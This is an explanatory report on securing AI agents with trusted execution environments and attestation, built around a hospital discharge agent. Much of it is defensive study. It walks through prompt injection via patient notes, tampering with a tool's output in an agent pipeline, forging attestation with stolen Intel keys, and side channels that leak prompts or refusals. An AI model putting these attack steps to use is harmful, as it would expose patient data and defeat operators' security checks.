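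The time between checks also matters. If the hospital inspects memory every *T* minutes and an intruder makes changes at a random time that last *d* minutes, where *d* is shorter than *T*, the chance of catching them is *d*/*T*. With hourly checks, an intruder who restores everything after one minute has a 1 in 60 chance of being caught. If the intruder leaves altered weights in place, the next check comes after 30 minutes on average, and the agent may have sent several letters by then.

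A failed check doesn't revoke a key the agent already holds. The hospital can limit the damage by giving the agent mail server credentials that expire after ten minutes and renewing them only after a new check succeeds. More frequent checks shorten how long a stolen credential works, but they use more processor time.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has put these ideas into its Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation. Invary, a company that sells runtime integrity software, describes three layers of evidence:

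- Platform: the workload runs in a genuine TEE with acceptable firmware and settings.
- Software: the operating system, containers, applications and their dependencies match an approved baseline.
- Runtime: the kernel, processes and network activity still look as they should after launch.

The attestation from the previous section covers the platform and most of the software. The runtime layer is the least mature, and Invary has a commercial interest in it. Even attesting all three layers would probably not catch the hidden instruction from 8:20, because every process is genuine and the agent reads a letter and sends an email, as it does all day. The hospital has to stop that attack with rules about what the agent may send and to whom.

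### Connecting a hash to source code

So far the hospital has compared measurements with "approved" values, but approval means little unless someone knows what the measured program does. A hash such as 9c41… identifies a file exactly but doesn't show whether the program copies patient records to another server. To find out, someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produced the file with that hash.

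Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the source code of the program inside the TEE. The model company and the service provider could own the code jointly, or publish it so that customers such as the hospital can read it too. The paper also cites a RAND report on protecting the most dangerous models. That report requires a developer to specify, audit and sign the code in advance.

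Computers run a compiled program, which can contain code that an audit of the source would miss. If the model company compiles the loader, it could add a function that saves patients' notes without including it in the published source. An outsider who has broken into the build server could do the same. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk about an SGX project that downloaded its build tools over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could have tampered with them.

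A reproducible build closes this gap. One party compiles the program and publishes the result. Others compile the same source with the same tools, and every copy should be byte-for-byte identical. If the copy that the hospital compiles has the hash 9c41…, the published program matches the source that the hospital read. The hospital can then use that hash as its reference value.

Byte-for-byte equality is hard to achieve. A compiler may insert the current time, or a packaging tool may store files in a different order, and either one changes the hash. Building an agent usually involves compiling the program, creating a container image and packaging that image for the TEE, and every step has to be reproducible. If any step isn't, experts can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, but this takes more work and gives less certainty.

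*Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) proposes running the build inside a TEE. The source goes into a sandboxed container, and the hardware signs evidence that links the source to the finished program. Developers don't need to remove every timestamp, and customers don't have to repeat the build, but customers do have to trust one more TEE and the compiler inside it.

Neither method covers code that nobody has read. An agent's container may include a base operating system, a Python interpreter and hundreds of libraries, and the hospital's own program may be the smallest part. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty base image, adding only what the program needs and auditing whatever remains.

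A valid attestation can also link an agent to inspected source that is no longer safe to run. Suppose researchers find a serious bug in last year's version of the agent. That version's hash still matches its published source, and its attestations are still valid, so the host operator can start it, exploit the bug and obtain the current key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The hospital prevents it by removing the old hash from the broker's list when it installs the fix.

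### Public logs and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A reproducible build helps the people who repeat it, but most users never will. A transparency log, which is a public list of approved software hashes, extends some of the benefit to them. The operator can add entries to the log but can't remove any without detection.

Such logs usually use a Merkle tree. With four entries, the root is

*R* = H( H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄) )

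To prove that *h*₃ is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₄ and H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂). The user's device combines them with *h*₃ and checks that the result is *R*. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. The operator could still try to show one log to most people and another to a single victim, so outside observers need to compare the roots that different users receive.

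Apple built its Private Cloud Compute service around this idea. When a request to Apple Intelligence is too demanding for an iPhone, the phone can send it to servers that use Apple's own chips. The design that Apple published in 2024 works as follows:

1. Apple adds the measurements of each software release to a public log.
2. Each server proves with a key rooted in its chip which release it is running.
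3. The phone checks that the release is in the log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed this check can decrypt it.
5. A server answers the request and then deletes the user's data.

The phone's software does the checking, so its owner needs no technical knowledge. Before Apple, or someone who had taken over its systems, could use altered software to read one person's requests, that software would have to appear in the public log. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of its entry in the log, so researchers could later find the alteration. The log therefore makes a secret change very likely to leave evidence, but a bad release could still run before anyone examines it.

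Researchers can download the releases, run them in a virtual machine on a Mac and check the log's consistency. Apple also offered rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. It has published source code for some security components, but not for the whole system, so outsiders can't rebuild a release and compare the hashes. For most of the software, they have to study the compiled program. They also test the service with demonstration models, so they can examine how it handles data but learn little about how the production model behaves.

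Apple's trust boundary encloses the whole server, unlike that of a confidential VM. Apple designs the chip, writes the operating system and runs the data centre. It has removed remote shells and general-purpose logging so that its own administrators can't look at requests. In the hospital's case, Intel or AMD makes the processor, NVIDIA makes the GPU and a cloud company runs the machine. No single company controls everything, but the hospital has more parties to check.

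Private Cloud Compute also avoids the hospital's hardest problem because it keeps no user data after a request, whereas a discharge agent with long-term memory has to keep some. The hospital could still use the same kind of log, recording the hash of every approved agent image and giving copies to its own staff, its auditor and the software supplier. A single dishonest employee then couldn't approve a malicious image without the others seeing it.

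### Two attested agents with an unattested tool between them

Many tasks involve several programs. Suppose the hospital splits the discharge job. Agent A reads the patient's notes and produces a summary. A commercial drug-checking service, tool T, takes the summary and returns a list of suitable drugs. Agent B writes the letter and sends it. A and B run in attested TEEs, and T runs on an ordinary server.

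If *x* is the set of notes, the process is:

*y*₁ = A(*x*), *y*₂ = T(*y*₁), *y*₃ = B(*y*₂)

The first attestation supports the claim that approved code produced the summary *y*₁ from the notes, and the second supports the claim that approved code produced the letter *y*₃ from the list *y*₂. Neither restricts what *y*₂ contains, so whoever controls T's server can replace the list with one that includes amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, and B will write a correctly attested letter that recommends it. More generally, an attacker who controls T can obtain any letter that B would write in response to some list.

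Forough and colleagues point out that protecting one component of an agent's pipeline doesn't automatically protect the rest. Memory services, tools, the path to the GPU and messages between agents may all cross the protected boundary.

Moving T into a TEE helps, but A, T and B also have to link their work together. Otherwise, somebody could give B a genuine list that T had produced for another patient. Each component could sign a receipt with its attested key:

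receipt = Sign( code hash, H(input), H(output), task number )

B then checks that the input hash in T's receipt equals the output hash in A's, and that both receipts have the same task number. With a third receipt from B, the hospital can trace the letter back to the notes.

Even a complete set of receipts doesn't make the letter true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of integrity. Computational integrity means that a given program produced a given output from a given input. Data integrity means that a program fetched its data from the source it names, but it doesn't show that the source is right. If T fetches an outdated drug table from the correct website, every receipt is valid and the advice is still wrong. The same is true if a hidden instruction in the notes misleads A.

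### Proposals for compound attestation

Compound attestation would give a relying party one verifiable result for a whole chain. Forough and colleagues list it as one of six open problems and find no widely established framework that combines the available parts into an end-to-end system for agents.

The simplest version already exists for a single machine. The IETF's general architecture for attestation lets a lead component collect evidence from the others and send it all to a verifier together. Intel's combined check of a processor and its GPUs is similar. This works less well when the hospital runs A, a drug-information company runs T and a third company runs B, because each may be unwilling to let the others examine its software.

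Other proposals add security to the protocols that agents use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents delegate tasks to each other. Among the systems that Forough and colleagues analyse, AttestMCP adds signed statements of what a tool server may do and authenticates its messages, while BlockA2A gives agents verifiable identities and records their interactions on a shared blockchain. Both would help B verify that a list came from T. But T's owner can sign a false list, so B also needs evidence of the code that T ran.

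Omega instead shortens the chain by running several agents in one confidential VM. If A and B share a VM, one attestation can cover both, and messages between them never leave the protected boundary. But the hospital couldn't include a tool in the shared VM if its owner insists on running it elsewhere.

Allen and colleagues discuss protected pipelines, which would authenticate data on its way from a source to a model. They argue that AI security needs defences for whole systems, because guardrails on a model's inputs and outputs will become inadequate as agents gain more access to infrastructure. Several of these researchers work for blockchain companies, which have an interest in such tools, but the drug-checking example supports their argument, because no guardrail inside B can reveal that somebody changed the list on T's server.

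All these designs also have to balance speed against freshness. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds per attestation, so attestation would take 24 seconds in a task with 20 calls between components if every call required a new one. Components can attest once and reuse the connection, but the evidence then gets older with every call.

Until a standard emerges, the hospital can depend less on T. Agent A can sign the allergy list and send it directly to B, and ordinary code in B can check every recommended drug against that list before the letter goes out. T can still leave out a useful drug, but the check will block amoxicillin if T recommends it.

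## Forged and borrowed attestations

The hospital's quotes, certificates and receipts all depend on signing keys staying inside the chips that hold them. In autumn 2025, researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract such a key from an Intel server. Anyone with that key can forge a quote with any measurements and nonce, and the quote will pass every check the hospital's key broker makes.

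### Why repeated data shows in encrypted memory

Server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt RAM deterministically. The ciphertext *C* depends only on the key *K*, the memory address *a* and the plaintext *P*:

*C* = E(*K*, *a*, *P*)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice under the same key, the ciphertext is the same both times. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this property as a major root cause of the 2025 attacks.

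Suppose the discharge agent always stores the answer to "allergic to penicillin?" at one address. "Yes" encrypts to a block that starts 7d, and "no" to one that starts c2. Someone who records the traffic between the processor and the RAM can't decrypt either block. But if they know one patient's answer, perhaps because they were the patient, they can work out which block means "yes" and then read every other patient's answer without the key.

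A counter *n* that increases with every write prevents this:

*C* = E(*K*, *a*, *n*, *P*)

If the processor also protects the counters, it can detect when someone replaces a block of memory with an older one. SGX on personal computers had this protection but could encrypt only 512 MB, too little to hold even an eight-billion-parameter model. *TEE.fail* explains that Intel dropped the protection on servers to reach 1 TB.

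The same leak can expose a signing key. Intel's attestation uses a common signature scheme, ECDSA, in which the signer picks a fresh secret number *k* for each signature and publishes two values, *r* and *s*:

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r* × *d*) mod *q*

Here *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the private key and *q* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* can solve for the private key:

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) × *r*⁻¹ mod *q*

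The signing program processes *k* a few bits at a time and uses them to choose an entry from a table of precomputed values. If repeated ciphertexts reveal the chosen entry, they also reveal those bits. Careful programmers keep the program's timing independent of *k*, but the values it stores still depend on *k*. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

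Lee, Jung and colleagues had already attacked enclaves through the memory bus in 2020. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* describes how they inferred a program's secrets from the memory addresses it used, which SGX doesn't encrypt. Chuang and colleagues cite that work as putting the equipment cost at around $170,000. At that price, projects that relied on TEEs could argue that only a well-funded laboratory would try the attack.

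The 2025 attacks removed that argument. In each one, the attacker fits a small device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot. The times in the table come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 assessment by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a network on TEEs.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue |
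| Memory generation | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, which is newer |
| TEEs | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time for the attack | Not stated | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| What the interposer does | Redirects memory addresses | Records traffic | Records traffic |
| What the attacker gets | Read and write access to SGX memory; corruption or replay of encrypted memory | An SGX attestation key | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys; a signing key from inside an AMD confidential VM |

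Battering RAM tampers with memory while the machine runs. Its interposer behaves normally at first and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. Intel and AMD had already released software fixes for a related attack from 2024, but KU Leuven reports that the new interposer bypasses them.

The TEE.fail attack requires a device at one memory slot and control of the host's operating system kernel. A host operator has both. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the platforms concerned as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. Asad and Grunseid used Xeon 6 machines for their B200 benchmark.

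On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted a signing key from OpenSSL inside a confidential VM, rather than the chip's own attestation key. These processors have a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory, but it doesn't help against a device attached to the memory itself.

### How an unprotected workload passed NVIDIA's check

Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave uses its own Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) to certify the quoting enclave's attestation key. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK. Both SGX and TDX rely on this arrangement, so anyone with a valid PCK can certify an attestation key of their own.

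Chuang and colleagues extracted a PCK from a server that had Intel's best status, "UpToDate". They made a new attestation key, certified it with the stolen PCK, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. One forged TDX quote contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as UpToDate.

Chuang and colleagues also needed evidence of a GPU in confidential mode. They took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own, without breaking NVIDIA's keys. They tested the combination on two applications that used dstack, one for programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing attestation while running without any TEE protection.

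Against the hospital, the same attack would work like this:

1. The host operator extracts the PCK from one genuine Intel server.
2. The operator starts a modified discharge agent on an ordinary machine with an ordinary GPU.
3. The key broker sends a nonce. The operator writes a quote with that nonce, the hospital's reference values and the hash of a public key the operator controls, and signs it.
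4. The operator obtains a genuine report from a GPU in another computer.
5. The broker finds both reports valid and sends the key to the patient records.

Attested TLS doesn't stop an operator from using a forged quote, because the operator chose the public key that the quote contains. A transparency log doesn't help either, since the operator can copy the approved measurements from it into the quote.

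The operator could also run the approved agent on a genuine TEE and read its secrets from the memory bus, which requires no forgery. Chuang and colleagues did this to Secret, a blockchain network whose validators all kept the same master key in SGX enclaves. They extracted a private key directly from one enclave and used it to get the master key.

### The missing link between the GPU and the VM

A GPU's report covers the chip and its firmware but doesn't identify the VM that the GPU serves. Gu and colleagues describe the report as proof intended for that VM, which can identify its GPU because the two share an encrypted session.

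The hospital's broker is outside that session and, like the client in CENSUS's test, relies on the VM's software to query the right GPU. If the CPU quote is false, the broker has no evidence that the approved software is running. Intel's combined check collects independent evidence from the VM and the GPU and forwards the GPU's part to NVIDIA, but two valid results don't by themselves show that the evidence came from the same machine.

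One proposed remedy, from *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), is to put the NVIDIA GPU's report and details of the machine in the user-data field of the CPU's quote. That field holds 64 bytes, so it probably contains a hash. This stops the operator from replacing the GPU report after the processor has signed the quote. But an operator with a stolen PCK can write the whole quote and put a borrowed GPU report in it.

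Direct access between the GPU and the VM's private memory would let the processor's hardware confirm which GPU is attached. The broker would still have to learn this from evidence the processor signs, so a stolen CPU key would probably defeat this method too.

### The vendors' reply in three settings

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by repeating its 2021 statement that its memory encryption does not protect against this kind of physical attack. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard catalogue number for a security flaw. It repeated this position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also puts physical attacks out of scope and says the company plans no mitigations. NVIDIA's threat model has a similar exclusion.

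The vendors documented this limit in advance. But many customers buy the technology because they don't want to trust the host operator, and the exclusion requires them to trust that operator not to open the server. Whether that trust is reasonable depends on who runs the machine.

Large cloud companies usually protect their servers well against physical tampering. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An attacker would have to get an interposer past all of that, install it on a live server and rely on every colleague who noticed to stay silent. The engineer worries more about attacks that are harder to notice, such as a secret government order or a change to the firmware that the cloud company supplies.

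The hospital also has to know that its agent runs in such a building. If it rents the server directly from Google, it at least knows whom it pays, but if it buys the discharge agent from a start-up, it has to take the start-up's word for where the agent runs. According to the engineer, a TDX or SEV-SNP report from Google's cloud has no Google signature tying it to Google's premises, so a machine in a basement can produce the same kind of report with Google's published firmware. Microsoft's Azure does sign a statement tying the report to its premises, but it adds a layer of Microsoft software that customers can't fully check.

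A small GPU host offers less assurance. The engineer says OVH and OpenMetal have TDX servers, but found that neither provided a signed statement of who controls the hardware. Without one, the hospital can't distinguish their attestations from those of a machine in an attacker's garage. The hospital can inspect the building and require physical security in the contract, but it then relies on the host's staff rather than on the chip.

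The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks removes most of the protection on an anonymous network. Some blockchain projects let anyone join with a computer that passes attestation, so the person with physical access to the computer may be the attacker. The WireTap team used a forged attestation to join Secret's test network and received its secret seed. The team recommended that networks stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted nodes. Every network that published a response already had other admission rules or added some.

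Running the agent on several anonymous machines wouldn't protect the patient records. Comparing the machines' answers can expose one that cheats, but every machine that holds the records is another place where somebody can steal them. The hospital should therefore keep patient data off such networks.

### What each remedy still trusts

| Remedy | Does it stop a key stolen from another machine? | What the hospital still has to trust |
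|---|---|---|
| GPU report inside the CPU quote | No | The CPU's signing key |
| Proof of location through a TPM | Not guaranteed | The cloud company's premises and certificates, and the TPM |
| List of vetted chips | Yes | Whoever keeps the list and guards the machines |
| Key revocation | Only once someone discovers the theft | The speed of the chip maker or the machine's owner |
| Memory encryption with a counter | Prevents this method of theft | New hardware and its makers |

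### Proof of location through a second chip

Ordinary attestation shows what code is running but not where. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding evidence from the server's TPM, a security chip that the cloud company has certified as its own. The verifier requests quotes from the processor and the TPM, then checks that both contain the same nonce and agree on how the VM booted.

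A dishonest operator might run the VM in a laboratory and pass its TPM requests to an uncompromised machine in the cloud. Rezabek and colleagues call this a "mix-and-match" attack. In their defence for a rented bare-metal server, the server's TPM records which host software started and releases a signing key to a virtual TPM only if that software is the expected version. The confidential VM then puts a hash of the corresponding public key in its own report. The verifier rejects the evidence if the hashes or the boot measurements do not match.

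A formal proof shows that the design resists relays, but it assumes that the attacker can't forge hardware signatures, so it doesn't cover an operator who already has a stolen PCK. The design also makes the cloud company responsible for physical security, on the argument that the damage to its reputation from attacking its own customers would outweigh any gain. In the simpler version for ordinary cloud VMs, the company also runs the virtual TPM, so the guarantee is weaker.

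The team built its prototype on Intel TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP measures the VM only at launch and lacks registers for the later measurements that the comparison needs. Sakurai objects that a TPM adds its own vulnerabilities and delays, and cites about 550 ms for a quote from a physical TPM and 300 ms from a virtual one.

### Lists of vetted machines

The chip maker's signed evidence includes each server processor's unique identifier, so an organisation can list the machines it guards. In Sakurai's design, the organisation signs a certificate for each chip's identifier, and the verifier compares the certified identifier with the one in the attestation.

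This stops the forged quote in the hospital example. The certificate for the stolen PCK contains the identifier of the server it came from, and that server isn't on the list. The operator would have to steal a key from a listed machine instead. In Sakurai's tests, each check added about 5 ms on TDX and SGX. He works for Acompany, which develops confidential computing, but he has published the code and the measurements.

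The hospital could also use device certificates to list which GPUs belong with each processor, and reject a report from any other GPU. This would make it much harder to borrow a report. The method works best when the VM stays on one server. If the cloud company moves the VM between machines, the company has to keep the list itself.

Intel has been developing a standard version of this idea, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes an endorsement as a signed statement that a specific machine belongs to a named owner. The Ritual engineer wrote earlier in 2026 that the tools weren't available yet. Intel has since released a first tool for extracting the identifiers, which Benny_Intel announced on the company's forum in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*. By September, Sakurai was describing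 the endorsements as part of Intel's attestation software.

Intel's scheme covers only SGX and TDX. For SEV-SNP, AMD can give a registered cloud company its own signing key, so a report shows which company's machine produced it. Sakurai reads AMD's documents as reserving this for cloud companies, so a hospital with its own servers probably couldn't use it.

An alliance that also uses the name Proof of Cloud is building a shared registry. Its members visit machines to confirm who controls them, and a majority must approve each entry. The registry therefore doesn't rely on one company's signature, but the visits are slow and expensive. The Ritual engineer found that only this human inspection was in operation in 2026, and that the public could not yet query the registry.

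None of these lists protects the hospital from the organisation that guards the machine. A technician with access to a listed server can still fit an interposer, and the attestation will remain valid. The lists also work only if nobody tampered with the server before it arrived. On Intel machines, the owner can run a factory reset on arrival, which creates a new platform identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one.

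### Revoking keys and changing the encryption

Intel can revoke the certificate of a stolen PCK, and verifiers that check revocation will then reject it. But someone has to discover the theft first, which may never happen if the thief uses the key discreetly. If the attacker still has the machine when it gets a new key, they can extract that one too. Owners can withdraw their own endorsements without waiting for Intel, which Sakurai considers faster.

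Past revocations have been slow. Unmitigated Risk's timeline records that in 2022, vulnerable SGX machines still had trusted status months after researchers disclosed the flaws. AMD's signatures can also be forged. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. A firmware update may therefore not restore trust in a chip whose secret has already leaked.

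The lasting solution is memory encryption that changes with every write and detects old data. Intel has indicated that it can't add this to current processors with a microcode update. Its newer Xeons have a mode that adds a cryptographic integrity check to memory, which Intel (2026) documents as an option for TDX. Intel recommends this mode to protect against redirected addresses, as in Battering RAM, but doesn't claim that it stops a device that only records traffic.

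Academic designs go further. In *SecDDR* (2022), the processor and each memory module authenticate each other at startup, then agree on a shared key and a counter to protect the traffic between them. This should make it much harder for a device between them to replay old data. The design requires new memory modules, and customers would have to trust their manufacturer. Replay protection alone doesn't hide repeated ciphertexts, so the encryption would still need to vary with each write.

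## Leaks and faults through shared hardware and traffic

Even if the hospital's server is in a guarded building and its signing keys never leave the chips, an outsider may learn something about its patients. The outsider might record the encrypted network connection, send requests to the same model server, or rent another part of the same machine. Each gives access to a side channel, an observable effect such as timing or message size that reveals protected data without decrypting it. An outsider who rents part of the machine may also be able to flip bits in memory, which corrupts data instead of revealing it.

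The IBM and Ohio State researchers were testing confidential mode when they found readable command headers between the processor and the GPU. The experiments below ran in ordinary mode, so their results may not apply to a confidential VM.

### What encrypted answers reveal on the network

Many model services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS encrypts these messages but barely changes their length:

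|*C*| = |*P*| + *c*

Here |*P*| is the length of a message before encryption, |*C*| is its length afterwards, and *c* is a constant. If each message carries one word, "penicillin" produces an encrypted message eight bytes longer than "no" does. An internet provider or the host operator can record these lengths and the time between messages.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much the size and timing of encrypted packets reveal about a user's question. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and mixed them with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They sent the questions to 28 models through the providers' ordinary interfaces, recorded these measurements, and trained classifiers to recognise the questions about money laundering.

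For many models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that get flagged. The researchers also estimated precision and recall for a more realistic mix, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about the topic. For many models, precision was 100% at a recall of 5–20%. If 1,000 of ten million conversations were about money laundering, an observer would flag 50 to 200 of those 1,000 with few or no false alarms.

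The attack recognises only topics it has been trained on, and it doesn't recover the words. Revealing the topic could still harm a patient if it is HIV or an abortion. The study tested single questions to chatbots, so it doesn't show how well the method works on an agent that makes many model calls per task.

After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding text of random length to each streamed message, and Mistral made a similar change. xAI also deployed a protection. Random padding hides the length of each token but not its timing. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses: padding, sending tokens in groups, and injecting fake packets. All three made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it.

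A TEE doesn't pad network messages, and the answer leaves the confidential VM over the same kind of TLS connection, so the hospital should assume that this leak remains. The discharge agent can avoid most of it by sending the finished letter in one message, padded to a fixed size, since nobody needs to watch the letter appear word by word. An observer would still see when the agent was working and roughly how long it took.

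### Why a repeated prompt gets a faster answer

Model servers often keep the KV cache from one request and reuse it when another request starts with the same text. This saves computation, but it also makes the response time depend on what other people have asked. The time to the first token is roughly

*t* = *w* + (*n* − *r*)/*v*

where *w* is the waiting time, *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt, *r* is the number already in the cache, and *v* is the number of tokens the server can process per second. With an 8,000-token prompt and a speed of 20,000 tokens per second, processing takes 0.4 seconds if nothing is in the cache. If 7,600 tokens are already there, it takes 0.02 seconds.

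An attacker can use this difference to test guesses. Suppose the hospital's prompts always start with the same instructions, followed by the patient's name and allergies. An attacker who knows the instructions and the name can send one prompt for each likely allergy and see which gets the fastest answer. The prompt has to match everything before the secret, because ordinary reuse requires identical text from the first token. The attacker also can't simply repeat a measurement to remove noise, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache.

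*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which attackers steal prompts through such timing differences. One of these attacks, SpliceLeak, targets systems that retrieve documents and reuse their caches even when the documents appear later in a prompt. The attacker sends requests to the same service and measures how long the first token takes to recover another user's private prompt. This is a concern for agents because they regularly insert retrieved records into their prompts.

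The attack works only if the service shares its cache between users. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, a 2025 study from Stanford, detected such sharing at seven providers, including OpenAI. A service can prevent it by adding a secret value for each customer to the key that it uses to look up cached text:

key = H(secret ‖ tokens)

Two customers who send the same prompt then get different keys, so neither benefits from the other's cache.

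The cost depends on how much text the customers have in common. In an eight-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each and two bytes per number, each token takes up

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

of cache, where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. A set of 8,000-token instructions therefore needs about 1 GB. If 50 hospitals use the same instructions, a shared cache holds one copy, while isolated caches need about 52 GB, which is most of an H100's memory. Each hospital also has to wait the full 0.4 seconds whenever its copy isn't in the cache.

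A hospital with its own confidential VM loses almost nothing by isolating its cache from other organisations. But its own staff and patients may still share one cache inside the VM, and confidential mode doesn't hide the resulting difference in response times. The hospital could share the cache for its standard instructions and keep everything after them separate for each patient. Forough and colleagues list side-channel leakage during token-by-token generation as an open problem for agents in TEEs.

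### Two tenants on one GPU

A tenant on the same machine can take more direct measurements. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines an Arm processor and a Hopper GPU in one module. The Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a GPU into slices for different customers. The researchers put the attacker and the victim in separate containers on separate slices. The attacker had no administrator rights, but both containers used the same GPU driver.

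The GH200 can move data automatically from the processor's memory to the GPU's. A hardware counter records how often the GPU accesses a region, and after 256 accesses the driver moves the page in use. The researchers found that the GPU has only 256 of these counters and that all slices share them. This allows the following attack:

1. The attacker accesses one of its own pages 254 times and then waits.
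2. If the victim uses enough other regions, the hardware reassigns the attacker's counter and the count is lost.
3. The attacker accesses the page twice more. If the page doesn't move, the victim was probably active.

A second method measures how long the driver takes to move a page. The driver takes longer when it is also handling the victim's work, so the pattern of delays depends on what the victim is running.

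The researchers first used these effects as covert channels, in which two cooperating programs pass messages that the isolation should block. The counter method carried 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. The delay method was almost as fast but worked in only about half the runs.

They then spied on victims that didn't cooperate. From the delays, a classifier identified which of 20 language models the victim was running with up to 94% accuracy. When they trained it on one provider's machines and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%, compared with 5% for random guessing. For one small model, they also estimated the combined length of the prompt and answer, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

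The length estimate depends on conditions that a hospital's server may not meet. It assumes one request at a time, and it uses the GPU program's shutdown to mark the end of the answer. A production model server keeps running between requests, so that signal would be missing. The experiment also used only 20 prompts, with answers of up to 128 tokens.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider the findings a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't require a shared link. NVIDIA is right that the attack reveals no text, but the shared counters mean that MIG doesn't provide the strong isolation NVIDIA advertises.

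Nazaraliyev and colleagues used ordinary containers, not confidential VMs. The GH200's Arm processor also lacks the Intel or AMD technology that NVIDIA's white paper requires for confidential mode. Confidential mode should prevent their arrangement because it assigns a whole GPU to one confidential VM, as *GPUHammer* (2025) notes, and each VM has its own driver. This is an inference from the design, not a test result, and it doesn't cover several agents inside one confidential VM, which would still share a driver.

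### Two tenants on separate GPUs

Giving each tenant a separate GPU removes the shared counters, but the GPUs may still use the same RAM. Song and colleagues used three multi-GPU servers and put the attacker on one GPU and the victim on another. The attacker repeatedly read its own buffer in the server's RAM and timed each read. When the victim's GPU wrote to RAM through the same memory controller, the attacker's reads took longer.

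The delay depended mainly on how many different pages of memory the victim used. At 4 GB/s, writes spread over a large area slowed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while writes to a small area had no such effect. The likely cause is the IOMMU, which translates a device's memory addresses. It keeps its translation tables in RAM, so writes to many pages require many extra lookups. The signal disappeared when the researchers turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on.

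The researchers tested the attack on language models that kept part of their weights in the server's RAM. The attacker could rank answers by length almost perfectly from the time the model spent generating them, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.998 across five models. These results count only runs in which the attacker could tell where each request started and ended. With the three larger models, the attacker could do this in six of nine runs. The researchers also set the length of each answer in advance. When they let the model end its own answers, the correlation fell to 0.71–0.80.

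Answer length can also reveal that a model refused a request, if its refusals are shorter than its other answers. The attacker detected refusals by one small model with 95.5% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for refusals and ordinary answers). For a 14-billion-parameter model, balanced accuracy was 65% and 82% in two runs, and a third run failed. The method didn't work on Mistral-7B, which rarely refused. Two cooperating tenants could also use the channel to send 20 bits per second, or a 256-bit key in 13 seconds.

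The attack on language models fails under many normal conditions. It works only if requests are a couple of seconds apart, the server's RAM is already busy (the attacker can create this load), and the victim writes more than about 2 GB/s to RAM for a sustained period. The attack did no better than chance on any of the four configurations tested of vLLM with LMCache, a tool that moves the KV cache to RAM. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a request had found its text in the cache. A hospital whose model fits entirely on the GPU is therefore a poor target. The attack is more likely to work on a hospital that keeps weights in RAM and handles one patient at a time.

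Song and colleagues didn't test the attack in confidential mode, and their other results don't settle whether it would work there. Transfers through an ordinary staging buffer produced no signal, and current confidential GPUs use staging buffers too. But in confidential mode the processor must encrypt and copy the data, and the researchers found that heavy memory traffic from a processor also slowed the attacker's reads. Future GPUs that write directly to a VM's private memory would not use the staging buffer, so the attack needs to be tested separately on current and future designs.

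The most effective defence was to put the two tenants on different memory controllers. This cut the delay that the victim caused in the attacker's reads from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. A customer can ask for this placement but usually can't check it. The victim can also hide its activity by constantly using 256 MiB of memory, which left the attacker doing no better than guessing. The researchers didn't measure how much this slows a real server.

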